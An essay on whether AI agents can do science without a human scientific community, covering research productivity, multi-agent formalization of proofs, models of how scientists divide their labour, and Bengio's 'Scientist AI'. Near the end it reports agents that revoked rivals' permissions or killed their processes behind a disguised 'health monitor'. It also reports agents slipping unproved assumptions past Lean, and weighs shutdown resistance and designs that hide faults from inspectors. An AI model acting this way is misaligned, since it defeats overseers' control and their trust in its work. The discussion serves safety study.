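In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Chad Jones and colleagues (2020) measured how much research it takes to keep up a steady rate of progress. Doubling the density of computer chips every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They estimate that research productivity across the US economy halves every 13 years (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2018). At that rate, keeping growth constant over a 40-year career would take about eight times as many researchers at the end as at the beginning.

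The burden of knowledge is only one possible cause of the decline in research productivity. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2019), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, distinguish it from "fishing out", in which people make the easy discoveries first and leave the hard ones. If researchers achieve less because they have more to learn, a machine that learns quickly could reverse the decline. But if the easy discoveries are gone, the machine would face the same hard problems that researchers do.

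Knowledge doesn't always accumulate, either. An astronomer who learned Copernicus's system, with the Sun at the center, could eventually ignore most of the calculations that earlier astronomers had spent their lives on. Similarly, Jones reports that while physicists were developing quantum mechanics, between 1900 and the late 1920s, the ages at which they earned doctorates and did prizewinning work fell, although both kept rising in other fields. Afterwards they rose in physics too. This supports the link between how much there is to learn and how long people train, but it also shows that the amount to learn can shrink.

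Tools can also spare people from learning. A biologist can use an electron microscope without knowing how to build one. Somebody still has to specialize in building microscopes, but the biologist doesn't have to list that person as a coauthor, so team size can understate how much science depends on specialists.

Others blame institutions. Gilliam calls the burden of knowledge hypothesis historically "flimsy". Westover's *The Burden of Knowledge and the Changing Landscape of Innovation* (2026) suggests that universities may demand more qualifications because more people have them, and points out that American doctorates take longer than European ones in many fields even though the frontier is the same. The workforce has also aged. Clancy's *Age and the impact of innovations* shows that the share of US scientists and engineers with doctorates who were aged 40 to 55 fell from about half in 1993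 to just under 40% in 2019, and that older scientists made up most of the difference.

Institutions probably explain part of the trend in age. They don't easily explain why a sudden influx of Soviet mathematics led to larger teams, or why the age at first patent still rises when Jones controls for the type of organization that owns the patent. So the burden of knowledge seems real, but nobody has established how much of the fall in research productivity it causes.

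### What carries over to a machine

A machine's training time can be spread over many copies. In the example above, learning all four topics at 12 years each takes 48 years, which is longer than a career. If a machine learned just as slowly but engineers made 1,000 copies of it, the training time would average about 18 days per copy. One model can also cover fields that few people combine. Claude, for example, has both formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and designed proteins.

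But a model that has read everything in training may still be unable to use it all at once. If a paper is 10,000 tokens long, a context of 1 million tokens holds 100 papers, and the articles published in 2006 alone would fill more than 9,000 such contexts. Models can also miss connections within a context when the wording differs. In 2025, Modarressi and colleagues hid a fact in a long text and asked about it in other words. For example, a model might have to work out that a character who lives next to the Semper Opera House has been to Dresden. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 99.3% on short texts and 69.7% on texts of 32,000 tokens. Newer models may do much better, but this difficulty matters for science because researchers in separate fields often use different words for related things.

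Models also learn rare facts less reliably than common ones. Kandpal and colleagues (2023) tested BLOOM, an early open model, on trivia questions. It correctly answered about 25% of the questions that had around ten relevant documents in its training data, and more than 55% of those that had around 10,000. Recent discoveries are usually in the first group, since only a few papers describe them. Giving a model the right document helps a lot, but a person or system has to identify it first.

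Even a system that reads everything will miss knowledge that nobody wrote down. In 1974, the sociologist Harry Collins reported that no laboratory he studied had managed to build a new kind of laser from written information alone. Those that succeeded had all been in contact with people who had built one. Machines can use such knowledge when people record it. Raccuglia and colleagues (2016) trained a model on reactions from old laboratory notebooks, including unpublished failures. The conditions it recommended for making new crystals worked 89% of the time, compared with 78% for conditions that chemists chose from experience.

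### Fish oil and Raynaud's disease

The best argument for using one system that reads everything is that specialists miss connections between their fields. Agrawal and colleagues model this by supposing that each researcher has access to *A*ᵠ of the world's *A* pieces of knowledge, where φ is between 0 and 1. If φ is one half and *A* is 10,000, each researcher has access to 100 pieces, or 1%. If *A* grows to a million, the share falls to 0.1%. Better search tools raise φ, which increases the share.

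A researcher who knows 100 pieces of information can pair them in 4,950 ways. A hundred such researchers with no overlap together know 10,000 pieces, but only 495,000 pairs lie within one person's knowledge. There are almost 50 million pairs in total, so 99% of the possible connections depend on two people sharing what they know.

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, found one of these connections. Researchers had reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous and platelets less likely to clump, and helps blood vessels relax. Others had reported that patients with Raynaud's disease, whose fingers turn white and numb in the cold, tend to have viscous blood, sticky platelets and vessels that constrict too easily. The two groups of papers didn't cite each other. Swanson, who wasn't a doctor, proposed that fish oil might help these patients. A small controlled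 trial in 1989 found that it delayed attacks in patients with the primary form of the disease, though not in those whose symptoms came from another illness.

A language model is trained on far more medical writing than Swanson had read. In 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, why models that had memorized so much human knowledge hadn't made a single new connection that led to a discovery.

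In a 2024 experiment, Balesni, Korbak and Evans trained models on pairs of invented facts in separate documents, such as the name of a person's spouse and the city where that spouse was born. The models did no better than chance when they had to name the city without writing out their reasoning, but they could combine the facts when they reasoned in writing. A model may therefore have learned about both fish oil and Raynaud's disease without connecting them until something prompts it to reason about both.

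Even if one system can read everything, most of the connections it finds are worthless. Suppose Raynaud's disease involves 50 factors like blood viscosity, and papers link each factor to 200 different substances. That gives 10,000 possible treatments. A laboratory that can test only ten of them needs about ten bits of information to narrow the list well, and reading more widely makes the list longer.

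AI systems have since made connections of this kind, such as Co-Scientist's explanation of how some superbugs spread resistance. José Penadés told *New Scientist* in 2025 that the system had put together pieces that had all been published separately. However, his team had given it one of their own earlier papers, which contained an important clue. In the same year, the nonprofit laboratory FutureHouse announced that Robin, its team of AI agents, had proposed using the glaucoma drug ripasudil to treat dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Tests on cells supported the idea but can't show that the drug would help patients.

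These cases partly answer Patel's complaint. In both, people had already chosen the problem, which ruled out most of the possible pairs before the search began, whereas nobody had asked Swanson about Raynaud's disease.

### Research teams since ChatGPT

If coauthors mainly supply knowledge and skills that one person lacks, AI should let people work in smaller teams. *This Time Is Different* (2026) reports that papers naming generative AI tools, such as ChatGPT, in their title or abstract have 3.05 authors on average, compared with 4.32 for papers naming the underlying algorithms. The tools are also spread more evenly across fields. On a scale where 0 means a perfectly even spread, they score 0.451 and the algorithms 0.656.

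That is only a correlation, and the lower concentration refers to fields, not to how teams divide their work. Some of the papers may be about ChatGPT rather than written with its help. Developing an algorithm may take more people than using a finished tool, and the comparison doesn't include papers without AI.

*Return of the solo author* (Matsui, 2026) provides stronger evidence. The share of papers with a single author had been falling for decades, but after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 the decline slowed or reversed in 23 of 26 fields. The change tended to be larger where coauthors do work that AI can take over, such as coding and statistics. There was almost no change in chemistry or physics, where people need one another to run experiments. Engineering had the largest change, but individual engineers became no more likely to publish alone, so a shift in the mix of authors or journals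 probably explains it.

The recent work of authors who published alone covered a 23% narrower range than that of authors who published with others, so working alone doesn't seem to have made people more adventurous. Matsui suggests that the solo authors are doing part of what they used to do in teams, with AI supplying the labor.

Scientists have become more specialized within their teams. Bianchini and Coroama (2026), in *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work*, examined statements of who did what in 117,211 papers from the journal *PLOS ONE*. After ChatGPT's release, fewer people shared each task and each person did fewer kinds of task, mostly in newly formed teams. Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, also found narrower roles, but they found that the average number of fields a scientist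 published in rose from 2.3 in 2022 to 2.8 in 2025. A scientist can do fewer kinds of task on each paper while publishing in more fields.

We can't tell how much of this AI caused. ChatGPT became available to almost everyone at once, so there is no comparable group of scientists without it. In Zheng and colleagues' study, the scientists whose writing showed the most signs of AI had already worked in more fields before 2023. Nee and colleagues found no clear difference in recent trends between subfields with a lot of earlier AI research and those with little. *Smaller, Younger, and More Visible?* (2026) cites evidence that AI is moving resources toward larger teams.

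### Division of labor among machines

Under the removal test, the specialization that a limited lifespan forces on people disappears in machines, because engineers can copy what took a long time to learn. Dividing work among machines can still be useful. The 1,000 agents that reproduced the Fermat proof divided the work to finish sooner, though none needed different training. Narrow models can also be better or cheaper at a single task, such as designing proteins.

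Dividing the work among agents also reduces the amount of reading. Suppose a project involves ten topics, each with 500,000 tokens of background reading, and needs ten rounds of work on every topic. One agent with a context of 1 million tokens can't keep all the topics loaded. If it reloads each topic every time it returns, it reads 50 million tokens of background. Ten agents that each keep one topic loaded read 5 million in total. If every agent also reads a 5,000-token summary from each of the others in every round, that adds 4.5 million, for a total of 9.5 million, less than a fifth of what the single agent reads.

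This saving could make agents miss connections like the one Swanson found, because a 5,000-token summary leaves out 99% of the background. If one agent had the papers on fish oil and another had those on Raynaud's disease, they might find the connection only if both summaries mentioned the viscosity of blood. But agents can change specialties far more easily than people can. A chemist needs years to learn mathematics, while an agent can load the other agent's papers and look again.

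## Whether a scientific community is needed

Agents can change specialties by loading one another's papers, but a scientific community does more than spread knowledge over many heads. It has at least four jobs:

- pooling effort, so that a project can take more work than one person has time for
- passing knowledge on to people who weren't there when someone discovered it
- keeping rival approaches alive while nobody knows which will work
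- catching errors that their authors missed

If these jobs need many minds only because nobody can copy or merge human brains, a single AI could do all four.

### Pooling effort and passing knowledge on

Machines also gain from pooling effort, mostly in speed. Martin and colleagues report that the 1,000 agents that reproduced the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem used about 2 billion output tokens, a third as many as the first proof. At 100 tokens per second, one agent would need about 230 days to write that much, while the 1,000 agents took 28.7 hours. The extra workers can be AI systems instead of other people. Fourie (2026) points out in *AI and the Research Team* that single mathematicians working with AI now produce research-grade results.

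Passing knowledge on looks more like a response to a human limit. Griffiths notes that what a machine has learned can survive its destruction if another copy has received it. He expects AI to need teaching and language only if it has to consist of "encapsulated agents", which can't read each other's contents directly.

Today's research agents are encapsulated in this sense. Copies of a model share everything they learned in training, but each then works in its own context and its discoveries during a project reach the others as text, so they need written records as much as people do. Human journals seldom publish failed attempts. Anthropic, however, reports that failed early attempts at the first Fermat proof still supplied about 7% of the final version's lines, excluding boilerplate. FormaTheoria, a system for formalizing mathematics from a team based at Tsinghua University, also records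 failed routes so that later agents don't repeat them, according to 韩 (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*.

### How vanity can help a community

In 1990 the philosopher Philip Kitcher asked how scientists should divide themselves between rival methods. Suppose ten of them want to find the structure of a molecule. Method A has a 70% chance of being sound and method B a 40% chance. If a method is sound, each scientist who uses it has an independent 50% chance of making it work. If *n* scientists use a method, the probability that it succeeds is 0.7 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ) for A and 0.4 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ) for B.

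If each scientist backs the method more likely to succeed, they all choose A, and the community succeeds 69.9% of the time. The tenth scientist raises that chance by less than a tenth of a percentage point and would be far more useful working on B.

Now suppose the scientists want a prize that goes to one member of the first team to succeed. Teammates have equal chances of getting it, and if both methods succeed, each is equally likely to be first.

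| Scientists on A and B | Community succeeds | Prize chance, each on A | Prize chance, each on B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 and 0 | 69.9% | 7.0% | |
| 9 and 1 | 75.9% | 7.0% | 13.0% |
| 8 and 2 | 78.8% | 7.4% | 9.8% |
| 7 and 3 | 80.1% | 8.2% | 7.6% |
| 6 and 4 | 80.6% | 9.3% | 6.1% |

The first scientist to leave A nearly doubles their chance of the prize. Others follow until three work on B. After that nobody gains by moving, because a fourth would lower their own chance from 8.2% to 6.1%. The selfish community's chance of success is half a percentage point lower than with the best possible split, and about ten points higher than if everyone had worked on the method more likely to succeed.

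Michael Strevens argued in 2003 that this also explains why science gives nearly all the credit to whoever is first. Society gains little from discovering the same thing twice. Because a weaker project often finishes second, this rule draws more people to the stronger project than rewarding every success would.

The scientists in these models know a great deal about one another. Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg objected in 2011 that real scientists have only a rough idea of each method's prospects and of how many people are using it. In their simulations, the community divided its work less well when scientists could see only some of their colleagues' choices. Scientists in Kitcher's example who cared only about the community's success would still choose six and four if they knew what the others were doing, so selflessness isn't the problem there.

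Ten copies of one model, given the same evidence and asked for the best method, may well all choose A, but a developer can assign four of them to B. Letting each copy choose by coin toss also works quite well, with the community succeeding 78.9% of the time on average. This task therefore requires trying more than one method, and competition for credit is a way to get people to do that when nobody can assign them their methods.

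The coin flip works only because someone has already narrowed the choice to two reasonable methods. If there were a thousand methods, most of them hopeless, the copies would need guidance about which to try.

### When it helps to hear less

Scientists may also abandon a rival approach after a run of unlucky results. In 2007 Kevin Zollman simulated scientists choosing between an old treatment, whose success rate they knew, and a new one that might be slightly better or worse. Each scientist used whichever treatment looked better, then updated on the results of everyone they were connected to. Groups in which everyone saw everyone else's results settled the question fastest, but groups arranged in a ring, where each scientist saw only two neighbors' results, were right more often.

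If a whole group gives up on a new treatment that is better than the old one, nobody produces the evidence that could correct the mistake. Suppose the old treatment cures 50% of patients and the new one cures 55%. Four laboratories each try the new one on 100 patients and drop it if fewer than half recover.

- If they pool their results, they have 400 patients, and the chance that fewer than half recover is about 2%. In that case all four stop.
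- If they work separately, each has about a 13% chance of being misled. But the chance that all four stop is only about 1 in 3,000, and any laboratory that continues can persuade the others later.

Working separately isn't free, since 44% of the time at least one laboratory wrongly returns to the old treatment for a while.

Zollman later suggested a real example. In 1954 the physician Eddy Palmer looked for bacteria in stomach samples from more than 1,000 patients and found none, but he had used a stain that doesn't show the bacteria well. Most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers, until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it in the 1980s. Zollman also found that stubborn scientists can protect a group in the same way as poor communication, though a group with both may stay divided for too long.

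It is less clear how widely the result holds. Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor showed in 2017 that it appears mainly when the problem is hard, with few scientists, small samples and nearly equal treatments. Otherwise, a fully connected group is about as reliable as a less connected one, and faster. Daniel Frey and Dunja Šešelja found that the benefit can disappear when the simulated scientists behave more realistically, for example by not switching methods after one disappointing result.

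Experiments with people have had mixed results on whether better-connected groups do better. Winter Mason and Duncan Watts (2012) had groups of 16 search a hidden landscape for the best spot, and the well-connected groups did better. Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd (2016) had groups combine ingredients into remedies, and partly connected groups made more progress than fully connected ones. These tasks differ from Zollman's, so neither experiment settles whether his result is right, but together they count against any general rule that scientists should talk less.

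When a team of AI agents shares a database, one misleading note can reach all of them within seconds. Slow journals happen to give human scientists some protection from this. A developer would have to build in similar protection, by delaying some results or keeping a few agents on the unpopular approach.

### Copies share blind spots

Of the jobs a scientific community does, catching errors is the one that becomes harder when its members are copies of one AI model. Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of the errors in a paper. If three reviewers make independent mistakes, all three will miss a given error 0.8% of the time. But if the reviewers are copies of one model, and half of the errors each copy misses are missed by every copy, then at least 10% of the errors will go uncaught, however many copies review the paper.

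Different models also make similar mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time. Random mistakes would match 33% of the time, since each question had three wrong answers. The errors of larger and more accurate models were especially similar, even when different companies had built them. Shashwat Goel and colleagues (2025) also found that mistakes become more alike as models improve, and that models acting as judges favor models similar to themselves.

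Different models also produce similar ideas. Liwei Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The answers fell mainly into two groups, one about a river and a smaller one about a weaver. A laboratory that asked all 25 for hypotheses might get much less variety than it expected.

In August 2026 Anthropic published experiments on how agents interact. *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese digest of the study, reports that agents built on the same model varied little in their important decisions. The researchers also divided the facts needed for a decision among several agents. Even the best groups chose correctly only about 85% of the time, less often than a single agent that had all the facts. Groups tended to follow the majority over the one member that held the crucial evidence, a finding also reported in *Anthropic曝光多Agent隐患！放一起乱成一锅粥了* (一水, 2026).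 Agents made more skeptical suppressed correct dissent, while those kept open were easier to manipulate.

People share blind spots too, so adding human reviewers doesn't guarantee that errors will be caught. A check helps when it fails in different ways from the author. It could be a person from another field, an experiment or a proof checker. The task requires that kind of independence, and a scientific community is only one way to get it.

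### Teams against single agents

A team may beat a single agent only because it used more computation. Yubin Kim and colleagues (2025) controlled for this by giving teams and single agents the same tools and token budget, in 180 combinations of model, task and team design. On financial analysis, which splits easily into parts, a team with a coordinator did about 81% better than one agent. On planning tasks in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse. Messages between agents take up tokens that a single agent could use to work on the problem.

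Anthropic's experiments included a search for bugs in 15 open-source programs, which suits a team because one agent's failure doesn't hold up the others. 冷眸 reports that 45 agents sharing a forum found 266 bugs with about 27 million output tokens, while agents working independently found 21 with 6.5 million. In the parts of the programs that both searched, the number of tokens per bug was roughly the same. The team used about a third as many tokens per bug overall, but about half of its bugs were in parts that the independent agents hadn't been told to search.

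The team had the advantage of deciding where to look, and its members developed tools and specialties along the way. Even so, only 12 bugs appeared on both lists, so the independent agents found nine that the team had missed. A laboratory that wants to miss as little as possible therefore has a reason to use both a team and independent agents.

### How agents formalized two enormous proofs

Formal mathematics is easy to divide up, because a large proof consists of many smaller statements that a computer can check separately. Dozens of agents worked on the first Fermat proof using a platform called Prove2Me. DAPLab (2026), a laboratory at Columbia University, describes the platform as a tree of statements linked by proofs. Any agent could split a statement into smaller ones, and the others could look up which pieces were ready to work on. The researcher in charge, Tianyi Peng, occasionally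 set priorities, such as finishing one theorem soon.

The 1,000 agents in the second run had no such platform. Martin and colleagues told the lead agent to divide the problem and assign the parts, and the 999 helpers to ask the lead about unclear tasks. Each worked on its own copy of the project and submitted finished proofs to a shared version, where an automatic grader checked them. The result was one-seventh the length of the original. But the agents ran on a newer model and started with 47 lemmas from the first proof, so we can't credit the improvement to team size.

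The other, larger project formalized the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. Roughly 100 mathematicians wrote the proof, which runs to about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of agents, which translated the proof into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, names 31 people who contributed mathematics, engineering or leadership.

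机器之心's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026) gives the fullest account of how the work was organized. Axiom first drew up a route with 108 milestones and about 380 tasks, and the agents then claimed tasks from it. Some agents split theorems into parts or searched for existing results, while others wrote proofs, reviewed statements or combined the code. An agent that needed an unproved result could hand it to another agent. Mathematicians dealt with the main obstacles, and engineers kept the system running.

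People were needed partly because, early on, agents repeatedly proved something slightly different from what Axiom had asked for. An agent asked to show that every group of some kind has a property might add an unproved assumption and derive the property from that. Lean accepted these proofs because the conclusions did follow from the assumptions, and Axiom had to delete tens of thousands of lines that depended on them. This was less of a risk in the Fermat projects, because one run used statements fixed in advance and the other ended by automatically comparing the theorem with the standard version in Lean's main library.

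Then on October 13, dozens of agents wrote code all day and completed only one milestone task. The remaining problems contained so many smaller ones that the agents couldn't tell how close they were to finishing. Axiom's staff broke the work into smaller pieces and made the agents explain how the pieces would fit together. Subgoals eased the same difficulty in the puzzle experiments, but at Axiom people chose many of the subgoals.

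The project also tested how well the human community had caught its own errors. Axiom had to resolve 34 notable departures from the published record. The most serious involved John Walter's 1986 argument for the unbalanced group theorem, an important step in the classification. Walter had assumed that a certain operation on a family of groups never leads outside the family, and the agents found a case where it does. Mathematicians had relied on the theorem for 40 years, and Cook (2026) notes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that it is true despite the error in Walter's argument.

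Repairing the argument took both people and machines. Axiom consulted the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, and the main idea came from a theory Solomon proposed in 1976. The agents then constructed and proved a new result that completed the argument. Afterwards, Axiom's mathematicians found a shorter argument that didn't need this result.

In mathematics, a proof checker can replace much of the community's work of catching errors. But it can't check whether a statement is the one people intended, so both projects relied on definitions and theorems that people had already agreed on.

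### Can discovery do without anyone's plan?

Nobody plans science as a whole, but individual scientists do plan, so scientific discoveries don't show that a single AI could do science without planning. In Kitcher's example, the community divides its work well because each member predicts which choice offers the better chance of a prize. An AI that did the whole community's work might also have to do its members' planning.

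Zollman's scientists are better evidence for discovery without planning. Each uses the treatment that seems best so far, without looking ahead, yet the group usually finds the better treatment. The copies that toss coins don't plan either. Both cases show that a group can choose well between given options without much foresight from its members. But in both cases someone else supplied the options and decided what counted as success.

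Evolution generates its own options without trying to discover anything. Fungi were making penicillin long before anyone looked for an antibiotic. But this took an immense number of trials, each with a result that affected whether the organism survived, so evolution is a poor model for a laboratory that can run only ten.

People chose the Fermat team's goal and milestones, and some of the team's persistence also came from outside the agents. During the run, the software sent the lead agent 19 reminders of the time left, each encouraging it to keep going.

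AI teams may work better when their members don't have aims of their own. In one Anthropic experiment, three agents received conflicting instructions to convert the same program into different programming languages. 一水 reports that one model prepared to revoke its rivals' permissions, while another wrote a script that kept shutting down its rivals' processes and disguised it as a health monitor. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) tested everyday tasks such as sharing a budget or ordering food for a group. In all four settings, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone.

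Human science has to work with people who want different things, and competition for credit makes some of those differences useful by spreading researchers across rival approaches. A developer can get the same variety by assigning AI agents to rival approaches, without giving them anything to compete for.

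## Whether choosing experiments and subgoals takes planning over outcomes

After a developer assigns AI agents to rival approaches, each agent still has to choose its next experiment. Yudkowsky was right that designing an experiment involves planning, but that planning may extend only to the next result.

### What a test is worth

Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely, and a laboratory can afford one of two tests. One gives the right answer 90% of the time and the other 60%. On average, a test that is right with probability *p* provides

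1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits of information, where one bit would settle the question. The better test provides about 0.53 bits and the weaker one 0.03. The laboratory would have to run the weaker test about 40 times and go with the majority to be right as often as it would be after running the better test once.

An AI that chooses the better of two tests has compared the consequences of two actions, so it has done a small amount of consequentialist planning. But the score it uses to compare them measures only what the laboratory will know after the next result. The score doesn't depend on whether a patient recovers, anyone publishes the result, or the AI runs again.

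Choosing the best experiment sometimes requires looking more than one step ahead. Suppose the laboratory also has an error-free detector, but there is a 50% chance that someone has swapped the labels on its two lights. Reading the detector alone provides no information about the hypotheses, and neither does checking the labels alone with a known sample. Doing both shows which hypothesis is true. With time for two tests, an AI that looks one step ahead will run the 90% test twice, which together provide 0.74 bits. An AI that looks two steps ahead will check the labels, then read the detector, and get the full bit.

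A developer can fix this without making the AI plan further ahead, by also scoring what it learns about the detector. Checking the labels then scores a full bit immediately, so even an AI that looks only one step ahead will do it. But a score that counts every kind of knowledge also rewards learning useless things, such as the order of a shuffled pack of cards, which provides 226 bits. Someone has to decide which knowledge matters, and that amounts to setting subgoals.

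### Three senses of pursuing a goal

People who call research goal-directed may mean any of these:

- Searching inside a problem: trying possible steps toward an answer, as a mathematician does when looking for a proof.
- Planning a sequence of experiments: doing something in the laboratory now because of what it will make possible later, such as checking the detector's labels.
- Caring about what happens in the world: preferring some lasting state of affairs, such as a cured patient or a richer laboratory, and choosing actions of any kind that bring it about.

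A program can search for proofs without planning experiments, and an AI that plans a year of experiments could still have no preference about outcomes except to know the answer. The safety worry is mainly about preferences over outcomes, because an AI that wants a lasting result has a reason to stop people from switching it off before it succeeds.

Human science provides the best evidence that solving a given problem takes search. Kepler tried one ratio after another in his work on refraction, and so did the people who rediscovered his planetary law in Qin and Simon's laboratory. The size of hypothesis spaces also suggests that search is needed, so this conclusion doesn't depend on evidence from people.

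The evidence that discovery requires planned sequences of experiments is mixed. Drug companies test a molecule on cells, then on animals and then on people, because a failure in a patient does far more harm than a failure in a dish. But Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895 when a screen in his laboratory glowed unexpectedly, and he planned his experiments on them only afterwards. *Scientific Promise* (2026) quotes the philosopher Ian Hacking's remark that experimentation "has a life of its own", since it often develops independently of theory and produces new ideas, but adds that theory played some part in most of the paper's examples. Scientists can therefore make discoveries without a long plan, but they rarely experiment without any expectations.

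We can learn least from human science about whether discovery requires caring about outcomes, because every human scientist wants things. At best, we can compare scientists who want different things. The mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote in 1940 that none of his discoveries had made any practical difference to the world, and he was rather proud of it. He didn't need to care about applications to do great mathematics. But he also listed ambition among the main motives for research, so his case doesn't show what a discoverer with no ambitions could do.

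Watching what an AI does may not tell us which of these senses applies. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) examines a definition that calls a system goal-directed to the extent that we can predict its behavior by assuming it pursues some goal. If a mouse always moves toward cheese, we can predict this by assuming that it wants cheese, that it wants that particular piece of cheese, or that it just wants to stop being hungry. Similarly, an AI that picks the 90% test might be trying to learn which hypothesis is true, to get a drug approved, or to please whoever reads its report.

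Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Even if they are right, researchers can compare particular goals by finding situations where those goals favor different actions. For example, they could offer an AI a choice between an informative test and an uninformative step that would get a drug approved.

### Chess moves and rocket designs

Barnett and Gillen argued that an AI able to cure cancer would have to choose actions for their outcomes. A critic who commented on their report replied that an AI is directly dangerous only if it chooses outputs for their effects on the future. Many problems can be solved without considering those effects. People play chess in the real world, but a chess program can treat the game as an abstract puzzle and ignore everything beyond the board. The critic expected an AI trained on scientific problems to do the same by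 default, because a solution that leaves out the real future is simpler.

Gillen accepted chess and formal proof as examples because their rules are easy to write down and a program gains nothing by modeling the rest of the world. But nobody knows how to define a cure for cancer except by what happens to patients, or a good fusion rocket except by what happens when someone builds it. Gillen asked how an AI that ignored such consequences would avoid a design that fails because the metal is too weak.

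Gillen then raised a middle case, which the critic more or less accepted. The AI could look for the design that works best in a hypothetical world, where hypothetical people build it. It would consider hypothetical consequences in detail, but no real ones. Gillen thought this sounded like a consequentialist agent that was slightly detached from reality and couldn't learn anything or consider obstacles its designers had left out.

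That limitation matters more in some projects than in others. Suppose a rocket can fail in 20 ways and the model covers 17 of them. In the worst case, the first three prototypes each fail in a different missing way, engineers add each failure to the model, and the fourth rocket flies. A rocket company may afford three lost prototypes, but a drug company that needed ten years for each attempt would take 40 years to make four. Optimizing within a model therefore works best where real trials are quick and cheap, or where people already know most of what can go wrong. Claude's protein design came close to these conditions, since a laboratory had to test only a few designs for each one that worked.

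The safety of this approach depends on what the model includes. The critic warned against giving a simulation of a fusion reactor detailed information about how people might block its construction. Similarly, if a model for designing rockets includes inspectors who can reject a rocket, a design that hides its faults may score better than one with fewer faults, whereas hiding faults gains nothing if the inspectors are left out. People can easily separate the engineering from the politics when designing an engine, but this is much harder when running a clinical trial, because recruiting patients and persuading doctors are part of the work.

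The two also disagreed about what training would produce. Gillen thought that an AI's ability to handle new obstacles mattered much more than how simple its solution was, because that ability largely determines how useful the AI is. Neither cited an experiment that could settle this. Gillen did agree that a science AI without dangerous goals is possible in principle.

### A scientist that only answers questions

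Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, explain how Bengio's proposed Scientist AI would work. They argue that an AI can become dangerous in the way they fear only if it has three properties: intelligence, the ability to act, and goal-directedness, which means preferring one outcome to another. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence, act only by giving probabilities, and have no preferences about outcomes. It would do research in a cycle:

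1. A world model generates theories that could explain the data. It weights each theory by how well it fits and how simple it is. Every extra bit needed to state a theory halves its starting weight, so ten extra bits divide it by 1,024.
2. An inference machine takes a question and a possible answer, and estimates the probability that the answer is right by averaging over the theories.
3. An experiment generator proposes experiments, favoring those that should reveal most about which theory is correct.
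4. The system also estimates whether a proposed experiment could cause harm, and rejects it if the risk is too high.
5. People carry out the experiment or simulate it, add the result to the data and begin again.

The generator can learn to choose experiments without running any. The system picks a possible experiment, a theory and a result that the theory might produce, and calculates

log₂ [P(result if the theory is true) / P(result)]

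For the 90% test, a correct result has a probability of 0.9 if the theory is true and 0.5 overall, which gives 0.85 bits. An incorrect result gives −2.32 bits. If the theory is true, correct results are nine times as common as incorrect ones, so the average is 0.53 bits, the same as before. A neural network learns to estimate such averages, and the generator uses these estimates to select experiments to propose.

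This is one answer to Gillen, who asked the critic how an AI could judge the scientific value of a result without considering its uses. Scientist AI would value a result by how much it reduced uncertainty about the theories. People would still have to think about uses when choosing what to study. The generator also scores experiments one at a time, so it could miss the detector with the swapped labels unless its theories covered the labels or someone proposed both steps as a single experiment.

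### Training without a stake in the outcome

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, focus on the part that answers questions, which they now call the Predictor. Their main rule is that training must never reward it for what happens after people use its answers. They would also label most of its training text as claims that somebody made. If an author writes that a drug works, the Predictor learns that the author wrote this and has to estimate separately whether it is true. They want the Predictor to explain what people say without picking up their goals by imitating them.

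To cause a serious disaster, a Predictor would have to underestimate the danger in many related answers, in a coordinated way. Bengio and colleagues argue that few Predictors would do this by accident, and that nothing in the training would favor those few. They prove that, under their assumptions,

P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors, before training, among those that do equally well on the training objective. *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. The theorem doesn't give values for *R* or *C*, but Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect both to be small. They suggest measuring whether anything visible to the training process happens to distinguish dangerous Predictors from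 the others.

### What the design leaves to others

Bengio and colleagues discuss the objection that a competitive AI has to run experiments, look for information and adapt to what it finds. They reply that people, or code that people can inspect, could do these things while the Predictor remained neutral. Those people or that code would then have to do the planning. Being able to read the system's goals in its code would still make the system meaningfully safer. But the 2026 paper doesn't design such a system, and its guarantee covers only the Predictor.

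A user could also build an agent out of a Scientist AI by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to achieve some goal and carrying out the answers, as Bengio and colleagues describe in the 2025 paper. As a defense, they propose that the system refuse to answer questions, or to give answers, that seem too risky. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues that such a filter can't reliably block every harmful request to a more powerful AI.

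Even a system that only answers questions can change the world through its answers. Suppose a bank will collapse if a trusted AI gives it a 90% chance of collapsing, because depositors will rush to withdraw, but will survive if the AI says 5%. Either prediction would prove accurate, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the AI should give. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking what would happen if the answer had no influence on anyone. That question has only one right answer, though it may not be the answer a depositor needs. The problem is smaller in much of natural science, since a prediction about a molecule doesn't change how the molecule behaves.

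A network may learn to look ahead without being programmed to, as the chess engine Leela's did. That wouldn't necessarily make the design fail, because looking ahead within a problem is different from having a preference about the result.

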